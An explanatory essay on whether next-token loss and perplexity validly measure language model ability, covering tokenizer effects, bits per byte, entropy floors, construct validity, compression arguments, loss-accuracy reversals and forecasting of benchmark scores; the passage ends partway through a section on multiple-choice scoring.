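# Whether next-token loss is a valid measure of what language models can do

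## What next-token loss is and what makes a measure valid

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and computes how likely each possible next piece of text, or token, is. Next-token loss measures how well those probabilities fit what a writer actually wrote. The more probability the model gave to the tokens that came next, the lower the loss. The measure is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and its exponential is called perplexity. Developers train models by lowering it, use it to choose between designs, and often take it as a sign of general ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that rival developers adopt it as a common metric and let it inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Whether it is valid for these purposes depends on the conclusion being drawn, because a lower loss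 supports some conclusions almost by definition and others only with much more evidence.

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

For most models, a separate program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. Common words usually stay whole, rarer ones are split into pieces, and punctuation marks often get their own tokens. The tokenizer's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. At each position, given all the preceding tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one.

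To score a model on a text of N tokens, one looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm, and averages:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and the vertical bar means "given". A token with probability one adds nothing to the sum, and the amount a token adds grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. The loss is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

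Take a story that contains the sentence "He sat down at the kitchen table alone", and score only its last four words. Suppose each is one token, with these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| kitchen | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| table | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| alone | 0.1 | 2.303 |

The total loss is 4.605 nats, half of it from the word "alone", and the mean is 1.151. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean, 3.16. This is also the fourth root of 100, because the four probabilities multiply to 0.01. A perplexity of 3.16 can be read as the uncertainty of an even choice among 3.16 options, though no single position in the sentence was such a choice.

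### Scoring a text and writing one

The model doesn't write anything during this calculation. When it assigns a probability to "alone", its input is "He sat down at the kitchen table", whether or not it would have produced those words. This is called teacher forcing. The model receives the true preceding tokens at every step, so its own generation "never enters the loss" (*Controllable AI*, 2026). The procedure works just as well on a question with a known answer. One appends the correct answer to the question, runs the model once over the whole text, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, 2024). This gives the answer likelihood, which is different from the generated answer, the text the model writes by itself when someone asks the question.

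Generating an answer requires a rule for choosing tokens based on the model's probabilities. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token, adds it to the input, and repeats. If a full stop had probability 0.6 after "table", greedy decoding would end the sentence there, and "alone" would never appear.

Greedy decoding depends only on which token ranks first, while the loss depends on how much probability the true token received, so a model with lower loss can still write the wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer to a question is a single token. Model A gives it 0.4 and gives one wrong answer 0.5. Model B gives the correct answer only 0.3, but gives no wrong answer more than 0.2. Model A has the lower loss on the correct answer (0.92 nats against 1.20), but under greedy decoding it writes the wrong answer and Model B writes the correct one. Biderman and colleagues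 explain that a teacher-forced run can show whether greedy decoding would reproduce a target text word for word, which happens if every token of the text is the likeliest at its position. If a token fails that check, the run does not show what the model would have written from there on.

Longer outputs create another gap between next-token loss and performance in use. In use, a model's input includes its own earlier tokens, mistakes included. In a teacher-forced run, the true token replaces any mistake before the next step. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) calls the result a "comfort zone" because a model trained only this way never learns to recover from failure. Researchers call the mismatch exposure bias. How much it harms a given system has to be tested, and the harm should be smaller where later training used the model's own output. But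 a teacher-forced score can't measure that harm, because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes during scoring.

A published loss also usually describes a base model, which few people use without further training. Developers make a base model by pretraining it on a very large body of text. They then post-train it with example answers, human preferences or reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, where models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly says that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training lets the model use it.

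### When two losses are comparable

Suppose a different tokenizer cuts "kitchen" into "kit" and "chen", and a second model gives the whole phrase the same probability as before, one in a hundred. The total loss is still 4.605 nats, but it is now divided by five tokens. The mean loss falls to 0.921 nats per token and the perplexity to 2.51, although the second model predicts the phrase no better than the first.

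The choice of tokenizer can affect perplexity enough to change how models rank. Taylor and McCoy ran open models from several developers on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer split the text into 288,768 tokens, and the Mixtral tokenizer split it into 328,704, which is 13.8% more. Mixtral 8x7B had a better (lower) raw perplexity than Google's Gemma 3 27B, 4.10 against 4.74. Taylor and McCoy then divided each model's total loss by Llama 3's token count. This raised Mixtral's perplexity to 4.99 and Gemma's to 4.90, putting Gemma ahead.

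The usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. Bits per byte is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, the units of computer storage (a plain English letter or a space takes one):

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats ÷ ln 2)

The four words in the example, with the spaces before them, are 24 bytes, and 4.605 nats are 6.64 bits, so the score is 0.277 bits per byte with either tokenizer. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2019) explains that the conversion works because the amount of information in a test text is the same however one segments it. *Byte Language Models* (2026) still compares models this way.

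Bits per byte still depends partly on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, scored untrained models, which spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. These models have learned nothing, so they would all score the same if the measure were independent of the tokenizer. On English web text, however, the score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and two published tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte. The scores differ because common tokenizers turn frequent strings into single tokens, so even an evenly spread guess gives ordinary text more probability than unusual text.

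They also proved that no measure can fix the problem completely. Ideally, only the true probabilities would get the best expected score, identical predictions would get identical scores, and untrained models would tie. If untrained models with different tokenizers make different predictions, no measure has all three properties. Bits per byte has the first two but not the third. They conclude that "picking a metric is picking a question", which seems right. Bits per byte shows exactly which combination of tokenizer and model encodes a text in fewer bits. It is a less reliable guide to which model learned more, because part of the difference in scores may come from a difference that existed before training, though that difference need not be as large after training.

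For a fair comparison, both models must also predict the same text, down to the treatment of line breaks and document boundaries, with the same amount of preceding context. Biderman and colleagues give the example of a 4,500-token document and a model that can take in about 2,000 tokens at a time. A common shortcut is to cut the document into separate chunks, but the model then has to predict the start of each chunk with almost no context, which skews results in favour of models that accept longer inputs. Using overlapping windows and scoring each token once reduces the problem.

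The text must also be held-out, meaning that the developer kept it out of training, and free of contamination, meaning that no copy entered the training data by another route. A model can reach a loss close to zero on a passage it has memorised. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI took its held-out text from its own codebase. Private text is less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Measurement conditions can also change within one company. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a concern that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

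### The floor under the loss

No model can bring the loss on fresh text down to zero, because writers are not fully predictable. Suppose that in some context writers continue with "tea" 70% of the time and with "coffee" 30%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.611 nats. A model that gives "tea" 0.9 does worse, at 0.765, although it backs the commoner word more strongly. In general:

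expected loss = entropy of the text + mismatch between the model and the text

Entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself. The mismatch is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities are the true ones. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. This is a strength of next-token loss because a model cannot improve its score on average by assigning overconfident probabilities.

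Nobody knows the entropy of natural text, though one can calculate it for a coin or a die. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English passages, and *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) gives the resulting bounds as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. Language models provide only an upper bound, because a measured loss always includes the mismatch between the model's predictions and the true distribution of text. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 925 pieces of fiction and found a rate of 2.56 nats per token. At three to four characters per token, that is about 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, which is inside Shannon's range. The rate was lower for children's stories and higher for poetry, so there is no single minimum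 loss for English.

Attempts to estimate the floor on loss directly have been largely inconclusive. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) estimated that the best models of the time were at least 0.89 bits per word above it on one standard collection of text and at least 4.4 bits per word above it on another. *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences* raises the more basic question of whether a language's statistics are stable enough for its entropy to be well defined.

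How much progress a drop in loss represents depends on the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach on that text. Suppose a model's loss falls from 1.00 to 0.95 nats. The model has learned half of what was left to learn about predicting the text if the floor is 0.90, but only a fourteenth if the floor is 0.30. A reader can't tell from the loss curve alone which case applies.

### What validity means

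Psychologists worked on measures of this kind long before language models existed, because they test for qualities that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) gives the example of personality. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity, where a construct is the quality that a test aims to measure. Later theorists of testing, including Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, treated validity as the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. A score is therefore never valid or invalid by itself. A good vocabulary test can support the claim that a pupil knows certain words and, with further evidence, that the pupil reads well, but it can't support a claim about the pupil's honesty.

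A repeatable measure is not necessarily valid. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) distinguishes reliable benchmarks from reliable estimates of capability. Next-token loss needs this distinction because running the same model on the same text twice gives practically the same loss, but that consistency is no evidence of what else the model can do.

People use a lower loss to support at least three different claims. The most modest is that one model predicts a given text better than another model does. When the conditions for a fair comparison are met, the measurement is sufficient evidence for this claim, but only for that text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark Paloma to measure models separately on 546 domains of English and code, rather than assume that a result on one kind of text extends to others.

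A much larger claim is that a model with lower loss is more capable in general. The formula for loss does not include capability, so this claim needs other support. One source is theory, mainly the argument that good prediction is good compression and that compression requires understanding. Another is what psychologists call convergent evidence, which here means that models with lower loss should also do better on independent tests of reasoning, knowledge or programming. Raschka describes log-perplexity as a metric of prediction and not of success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it tracks perceived performance in practice, which is informal convergent evidence. Discriminant evidence is also needed to show that loss does not merely follow something irrelevant, such as familiarity with the layout of the test documents. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks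 Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) goes beyond separate correlations and calls for a nomological network, Cronbach and Meehl's term for a worked-out theory of how a construct relates to other constructs and to what one can observe. The independent tests need checking too, because agreement with a benchmark lends loss little support if the benchmark does not measure what its name suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines the convergent and discriminant validity of 56 AI benchmarks.

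The third claim is that the model will show a particular behaviour, such as giving a user's new address when asked or admitting that it does not know. This claim needs criterion evidence, which means observing the behaviour itself in the version of the model that people will use. Loss on the correct answer cannot replace that evidence, even when it is measured on exactly the right question. Suppose a meeting is at four in the afternoon, and two models each give a correct reply 80% of the time. The first gives "4 pm" a probability of 0.7 and "four o'clock" 0.1, while the second gives each wording 0.4. If the reference answer is "4 pm", their losses are 0.36 and 0.92 nats, but a user would find them equally dependable. Schaeffer and Koyejo proved that when several wordings count as the same answer, no score can be strictly proper for the exact wording and also depend only on whether the answer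 is right.

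## Does predicting text well require or guarantee ability?

The main argument for reading next-token loss as a sign of general ability is about compression. According to Pachocki, the many methods of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, "training a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor) on a very large corpus of data". The argument has three steps. First, a good predictor of text is a good compressor of text. Second, once a model has learned the easy regularities, it can compress further only by modelling whatever produced the text. Third, falling loss should therefore go with growing ability. The first step is a theorem, but the other two are open to dispute.

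### Prediction and compression

A lossless compressor turns a text into a shorter string of bits from which a decoder can recover the text exactly. Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless compressor can use fewer bits, on average, than the entropy of the source. With a good predictor, a method called arithmetic coding comes very close to that limit.

In the earlier example, "He sat down at the kitchen table alone", the last four words had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. To compress them, the encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives every possible next token a share equal to its probability. The next token is "the", so the encoder keeps the half that belongs to "the" and divides it in the same way. It then keeps the quarter of that half that belongs to "kitchen", and so on. After "alone", the remaining interval has a width of 0.01, the product of the four probabilities.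 The encoder sends enough binary digits to identify that interval. The total loss was 6.64 bits, and eight digits are always enough for an interval of this width. The decoder runs the same model, makes the same divisions and recovers the words, which would take 192 bits as plain text.

The length of the code is therefore the total next-token loss in bits plus a small overhead. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) shows that this overhead is at most 2 bits for a whole text, however long. The paper also shows that building a predictor out of a compressor works in general only if the compressor is monotone, meaning that its encoding keeps texts in alphabetical order. Without that condition, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which much of cryptography depends). There would then be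 sources of text that a fast program can compress perfectly but no fast program can predict well. So Pachocki's "equivalently" is a little too strong, but the argument only needs predictors to be compressors.

Calling a language model a good compressor can be misleading because the decoder needs a copy of the model. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) compressed a megabyte of 2026 news articles with Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, needed 0.80 bits per byte and the 14-billion-parameter model needed 0.60, compared with 3.03 for the common program gzip. Including the 600 megabytes of the smallest model's weights raises its total to 4,801 bits per byte. With the weights included, it would have to compress about 2.9 gigabytes of similar news before it beat zstd, a stronger conventional program.

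Greene counts the weights because a program could otherwise contain the whole text and print it. Held-out text also guards against this, and Greene's news articles appeared a year after the Qwen3 weights were released. *tufazip* (He, 2026) compresses a billion bytes of Wikipedia without sending most of the weights. The encoder and decoder start from the same small model and train it further in exactly the same way as they work through the file, so the decoder can rebuild every later version. The result took up 105.39 megabytes, including the starting weights and the decoder, or 0.84 bits per byte. The size of such a file depends on the loss at every stage of training, so faster learning makes the file smaller. The held-out loss of a finished model doesn't show how quickly it learned.

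### From compression to ability

Predicting text well can require ability, as arithmetic shows. Suppose a text contains sums with three-digit answers, each answer a single token. A model that has learned only that some three-digit number comes next spreads its probability evenly over 900 candidates and has a loss of 6.80 nats on each answer. A model that can add might give the right answer a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01 nats. At some point, lowering the loss further requires a model that can add or one that has memorised a table of sums, and with longer numbers the table soon becomes too big to store. The same reasoning applies to chess commentary, proofs and bug reports. A model with the lowest possible loss on all human writing would have to continue each of these texts with the same probabilities as the people who write them.

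However, no model is known to have reached the floor, and the reasoning is much weaker for models well above it. Learning to add lowers the total loss on the ten sums by about 68 nats, which lowers the average loss over the whole text by 0.0068. A model could get almost the same reduction by raising its probability for 300 commas from 0.4 to 0.5, and the average loss would not show which improvement it had made. An ability that matters a great deal to users may lower the loss very little because few tokens depend on it, and a small test text might not show the difference at all.

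The third step therefore needs evidence from real models. An early source was GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. It was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network, and the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* took its success as a sign that networks gain new abilities as they absorb more data and computation. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) then tested the link between prediction and ability in 31 public models from different developers. It measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, and compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning. Across all areas, the correlation between bits and average benchmark score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that the points fall exactly on a downward line. Within each area,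 it was around −0.95.

Huang and colleagues call the linear relation "a universal principle", but some of their own results suggest that it holds more narrowly. The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the benchmark, such as when they compared loss on general web pages with mathematics scores. DeepSeek's coding models scored consistently above the line. The researchers left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models had probably seen benchmark questions in training. They also tested only base models that were already well trained. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) later revisited the question for programming.

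The correlation could also arise because developers who spend more on computation and data tend to get both a lower loss and better benchmark scores. The two would then move together even if some abilities owed little to better prediction. This may not matter to a forecaster as long as developers keep building models in the same way, but it matters a lot for a rule that uses loss as a stand-in for ability, because a developer can change methods.

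Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, speculate that most capabilities are monotonic functions of loss, meaning they never get worse as loss falls. They are less sure about models trained with reinforcement learning or on their own output, because these models can acquire skills that predicting human text doesn't require. Even a perfectly monotonic relation would not show at what loss a given ability appears. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. If he is right, people have been able to match abilities to loss values only after training the models and observing what they could do.

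### Capable systems with a high loss

The compression argument infers ability from low loss, but a model with a high loss can also be capable. Suppose we take a very capable model, set the probability of every token containing the letter Z to zero, and scale up the other probabilities so that they again add up to one. The new model can still prove theorems and write programs, as long as it can avoid words like "size" and "zero". But its loss on any test text containing "size" is infinite, because it gives the true token a probability of zero.

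A small change can make the infinite loss finite. Suppose someone mixes the model's probabilities with an even guess over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, giving the guess a weight of 1%. Every Z token now has a probability of one in ten million and a loss of 16.1 nats. If one token in 500 contains a Z, these tokens contribute 0.032 nats to the average, and the mixing adds at most 0.01 nats to the loss on each of the others. The average loss falls from infinite to nearly ordinary, although the model has learned nothing. So an infinite loss can come from one narrow and harmless behavior. Training a model to answer in a particular style also raises its loss, but by less. Huang and colleagues left out such models because a model fine-tuned on questions and answers no longer predicts arbitrary text.

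People are a less artificial example. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 participants guess each next token in passages of web text, revealing the right one after every guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection, and GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model by current standards, beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, were each right between 26% and 32% of the time.

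Measuring human perplexity requires probabilities rather than single guesses, but nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. In a second experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues therefore showed 54 people a passage with two candidate tokens, one real and one from a small language model, GPT-2 small, and asked how likely it was that a given candidate was the real one. An answer of 80% implies that the person finds that token four times as probable as the other. With enough of these ratios for a passage, one can estimate the probability that people give to the true token, because the probabilities of all tokens add up to one. The estimated human perplexity was again worse than that of small models.

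The second result is less reliable than the first. It rests on 120 passages and assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind. Participants could choose only among eleven fixed percentages, and some found the scoring hard to understand. Shlegeris and colleagues think part of the gap arises because people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities, which match how often things turn out to be true. Unfamiliar tokens also made the guessing game harder for people. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, the models' lead shrank considerably.

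Even so, the people in these experiments could write far more coherent text than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor must spread its probability over all the plausible ones. Knowledge that has little to do with writing well, such as how often a rare surname occurs, also improves prediction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may have predicted better than people partly because they store more general knowledge, and that a model could do so and still plan badly.

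A defender of the compression argument can reply that people did not learn by predicting web text, so their poor scores are weak evidence about systems that did. This reply is fair, and lower loss can still indicate greater ability among models trained in similar ways. But the reply does not show that ability requires low loss. A safety limit that treats models with higher loss as lacking dangerous abilities would depend on that assumption, and there is already some evidence against it in models as well as people. Ivanov (2026) estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open models did overall.

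### Accuracy and confidence

Even the lowest possible loss doesn't guarantee correct answers, because a model reaches it by matching what people write, including their mistakes. If 60% of the pages that pose a certain riddle give the same wrong answer, a perfect predictor gives that answer a probability of 0.6, and greedy decoding outputs it.

Comparing two imperfect models raises a more practical problem. Suppose both answer the same questions, using greedy decoding and one token per answer.

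| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 90% | 80% |
| Probability of the true token when right | 0.99 | 0.7 |
| Probability of the true token when wrong | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Loss in nats | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Model A's loss is −0.9 × ln 0.99 − 0.1 × ln 0.001, and nearly all of it (0.69 of the 0.70) comes from the one answer in ten that it gets wrong. Model B makes twice as many mistakes but has the lower loss because it gives the true token a reasonable probability each time. Choosing the model with the lower loss would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one. This would still be true if answers were drawn at random according to the models' probabilities, since Model A would be right 89% of the time and Model B only 60%. The loss ranking depends on very small probabilities. Model A would have the lower loss if, in its wrong answers, it gave the true token a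 probability slightly above 0.0025 instead of 0.001.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, worked out how such reversals arise in a simple case. Every question has two possible answers, and the model always gives its preferred answer the same probability, 1 − γ, which leaves γ for the other one. If its accuracy is a, its loss is

L = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

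Now let the model become more confident, so that γ shrinks by an amount Δ. Setting the old and new losses equal gives the accuracy a′ at which the two models tie:

a′ = (L + ln(γ − Δ)) ÷ (ln(γ − Δ) − ln(1 − γ + Δ))

These break-even points, plotted against the change in confidence, form what Veličković and colleagues call an iso-perplexity curve. A new model has a lower loss than the old one only if its accuracy lies above the curve.

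A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a loss of 0.50. A new version with a confidence of 0.99 must be right more than 89.3% of the time to get a lower loss, so a version that is right 88% of the time would have a higher loss despite being more accurate. Loss can also improve when accuracy falls. A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 0.55. If its confidence rises to 0.8, its loss improves even if its accuracy falls to 77%. As confidence approaches certainty, the accuracy needed to break even approaches 100%, because a single mistake made with complete certainty incurs an infinite loss.

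One could reply that overconfidence is a real fault and that loss should penalize it. Suppose that Model A assigns a probability of 0.99 to all its answers, right or wrong, while Model B assigns 0.5 to its wrong answers. A clinic that uses Model B to read forms could catch all the mistakes by having a person check every entry with a probability below 0.6, which would be a fifth of the entries. With Model A, no threshold separates the mistakes from the correct entries, so one entry in ten would be wrong without any warning. Model B, which has the lower loss, may well be the better model for the clinic.

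The reply is sound but limited, and the two-answer case strengthens it. If each model's confidence matched its accuracy, a model that is right 90% of the time would have a loss of 0.33, lower than the 0.50 of a model that is right 80% of the time. A simple adjustment can often bring an overconfident model close to this match by softening its probabilities without changing which answer it ranks first. But the reply defends loss as a measure of accuracy and calibration together. A lower loss doesn't establish which model gives more correct answers, because the improvement could come from either accuracy or calibration.

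An adjustment that works on one kind of input may also fail on another. Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to say whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They saved a copy every 100 training steps and tested the copies on new strings. On strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so choosing the copy with the lowest loss would have worked well. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst losses and was one of the most confident. This was a toy task known to be hard for Transformers, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen with large models on ordinary text.

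### A wrong answer with almost no loss

Veličković and colleagues also proved that a model can get an output wrong with almost no effect on its average loss. In their copying task, the model receives a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol and must write the string out again. The proof assumes a decoder-only Transformer, in which each position can use only the tokens up to that point, and compact position embeddings, meaning roughly that the numbers marking each token's place stay within a bounded range. Most common position schemes satisfy this. The proof also assumes greedy decoding and software that keeps every probability above some tiny minimum, so no single token can have an infinite loss. This last assumption rules out the case of the missing letter Z.

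The argument relies on a continuity theorem that Pasten and other researchers proved in 2025. If two inputs have the same length and the same last token, and differ in a small enough fraction of their positions, such a Transformer gives nearly the same probabilities for both. Suppose the model correctly copies every prefix of an endless string, such as all zeros, and always gives the right bit a probability well above one half. If we change one zero in a very long prefix to a one, the model's probabilities hardly change, because the two inputs differ in such a small fraction of their positions. Zero remains the most likely bit throughout, so the model wrongly writes all zeros again.

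The mistake barely raises the average loss. Suppose the model gives zero a probability of 0.999 at every position. Its average loss on a string of 1,000 zeros is 0.001 nats. If one zero is changed to a one, the loss at that position is 6.9 nats, and the average rises to 0.008. In a string of 100,000 bits, the same change raises the average only to about 0.0011. If the model's confidence in zero approaches certainty slowly enough as the strings get longer, its average loss on the altered strings approaches zero, even though it still gets every one of them wrong. Training would not easily correct this, because the one bad position also contributes almost nothing to the average error signal.

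Veličković and colleagues compute the loss along the model's own output rather than under teacher forcing, but the argument should carry over. Under teacher forcing, the changed bit would appear in the copy as well as in the original, so the input would differ from the all-zero case in two positions instead of one. The continuity theorem does not apply right after the changed bit, because the last tokens differ there, but this adds only one more limited loss term, which also shrinks in the average.

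They tested the prediction on a small Transformer trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits and on Google's Gemma 3 4B, using a string of 0s and the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the probabilities and losses for the two inputs moved closer together, while the chance of copying the final 1 correctly fell sharply. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

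For ordinary use, the theorem is best read as a warning about averages over long outputs. It proves that bad cases exist, but not how common they are or at what length they begin for any particular model. The failure it describes is a single wrong bit in a very long string. One wrong token in 100,000 would hardly matter in a summary of a novel, but in a list of bank account numbers it could send money to the wrong person. Someone who knows in advance which tokens matter can score them separately, and in the example above the changed bit would then stand out with a loss of 6.9 nats. The reversal between Model A and Model B is harder to avoid, because it can happen even when the test contains only the tokens that matter.

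## How well loss predicts benchmark scores

Before paying for a large training run, developers want to predict the finished model's benchmark score. Small models are much cheaper to train, but they may get almost nothing right on a hard benchmark, and scores near zero show no trend to extend. Their losses are more useful because loss usually falls smoothly as training runs get bigger. Researchers therefore often predict the large model's loss from the amount of computation, then predict its score from that loss. The second prediction only works if loss tracks ability on the benchmark, so the accuracy of past predictions is some of the best evidence of how well it does.

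### Forecasting in two steps

The first step uses a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the losses of smaller runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most popular form, which in simpler letters is

loss = E + A ÷ pᵃ + B ÷ dᵇ

Here p is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), d is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The last two terms shrink as parameters and data increase, leaving E, an estimate of the lowest achievable loss.

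The second step fits a curve from loss to score. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, use an S-shaped one:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ × loss))

Suppose b₀ is 10, b₁ is −20, and the loss is in bits per byte. A small model with a loss of 0.80 then scores 0.2%, and a bigger one with a loss of 0.70 scores 1.8%. At 0.55 the score is 27%. With only the first two scores, and some noise in each, it would be very hard to tell where the curve starts to climb. Once it is climbing, small errors in the forecast loss change the predicted score a lot. If the forecast is 0.54 or 0.56 instead of 0.55, the predicted score becomes 31% or 23%.

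Both problems appeared when van Adrichem and colleagues tried the method on Delphi, a series of open base models that share one training recipe. They used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and the largest Delphi model solves about 26% of them. Forecasts from the smaller models alone were close to zero at every size, and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 percentage points. The researchers then added eleven stronger models from outside Delphi to help fit the second curve, which relates loss to score. The curve now fitted well, but small errors in predicted loss still caused large errors in predicted score, because the largest model was near the steepest part of the curve. A frontier developer couldn't use this fix, since no stronger public models would exist.

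*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that forecasting scores directly from computation was consistently more accurate than forecasting loss first and then using it to forecast scores, even though the loss was measured on the task itself. It also found that errors in the loss forecast grow in the second step.

Another remedy is to make the benchmark easier. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models part of a worked solution, measured how their scores rose with the size of the hint, and extrapolated to a larger model with no hint. Across three benchmarks and several model families, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for a curve fitted to the same models' ordinary scores. So the small models differed in ways that mattered for larger models' scores, but revealing those differences required testing the small models'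 answers with hints.

### Models that share their training data

Loss predicts benchmark scores most reliably when the models were trained on the same text. Lourie and colleagues describe earlier work in which models with equal loss had similar capabilities despite differences in size, architecture, training settings and tokenizer, as long as the training data stayed fixed. They tested this with two versions of the Transformer that differ in where they rescale their activations. On several easy benchmarks, both versions followed the same trend between loss and score.

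Some changes to the training data don't seem to affect how well loss predicts benchmark scores. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), some models saw the same text several times and others also trained on paraphrases of it. On every task, all the runs fell on a single curve, with scores improving steadily as held-out loss fell. The result is clear, but the models were tiny by current standards (14 million to 600 million parameters), and paraphrases are about as close to the original data as new data can get.

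However, a common curve doesn't predict what happens at a loss that no model has reached yet. Lourie and colleagues argue that a researcher who only wants to improve a design doesn't need to know this. If design A reaches every level of loss with less compute than design B, and equal loss means equal ability, then A also reaches every level of ability with less compute, whatever those abilities turn out to be. This seems to me the best argument for using loss in research. It depends on the data staying fixed, and Lourie and colleagues say that changing the data breaks the correspondence between loss and ability.

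Comparing designs far beyond the measured sizes is risky. Lourie and colleagues could not see a scaling law when they tried only 4 training configurations at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. When they repeated the fit on independent samples of runs, the estimated floor E varied widely. At large enough scales, a comparison of two designs depends mainly on these uncertain estimates of the floor.

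When the training data varies, a single loss figure may not be enough to predict benchmark scores. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) still uses loss to predict scores for different mixtures of training text, but an accurate fit required losses on more than 200 separate validation sets.

### Why the wrong answers matter

Loss is an imperfect predictor of benchmark scores partly because of how benchmarks turn probabilities into scores. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied multiple-choice tests, which usually count the option with the highest probability as the model's choice. The score therefore depends on how the remaining probability is divided, which the loss on the right option ignores.

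Suppose a question has four options, and most of the probability goes to text that isn't an option at all.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| Probabilities of the other two | 0.01 and 0.005 | 0.01 and 0.005 |
| Loss on the right option, in nats | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Right option's share of the four | 40% | 38% |
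| Choice | right | wrong |

The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability, so its loss on that answer falls by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But the probability of the tempting wrong answer has more than tripled, and the model now picks it. Something like this could easily happen in training, because a model that learns what kind of answer a chemistry question calls for will raise the probability of several plausible chemicals before it learns which one is correct.

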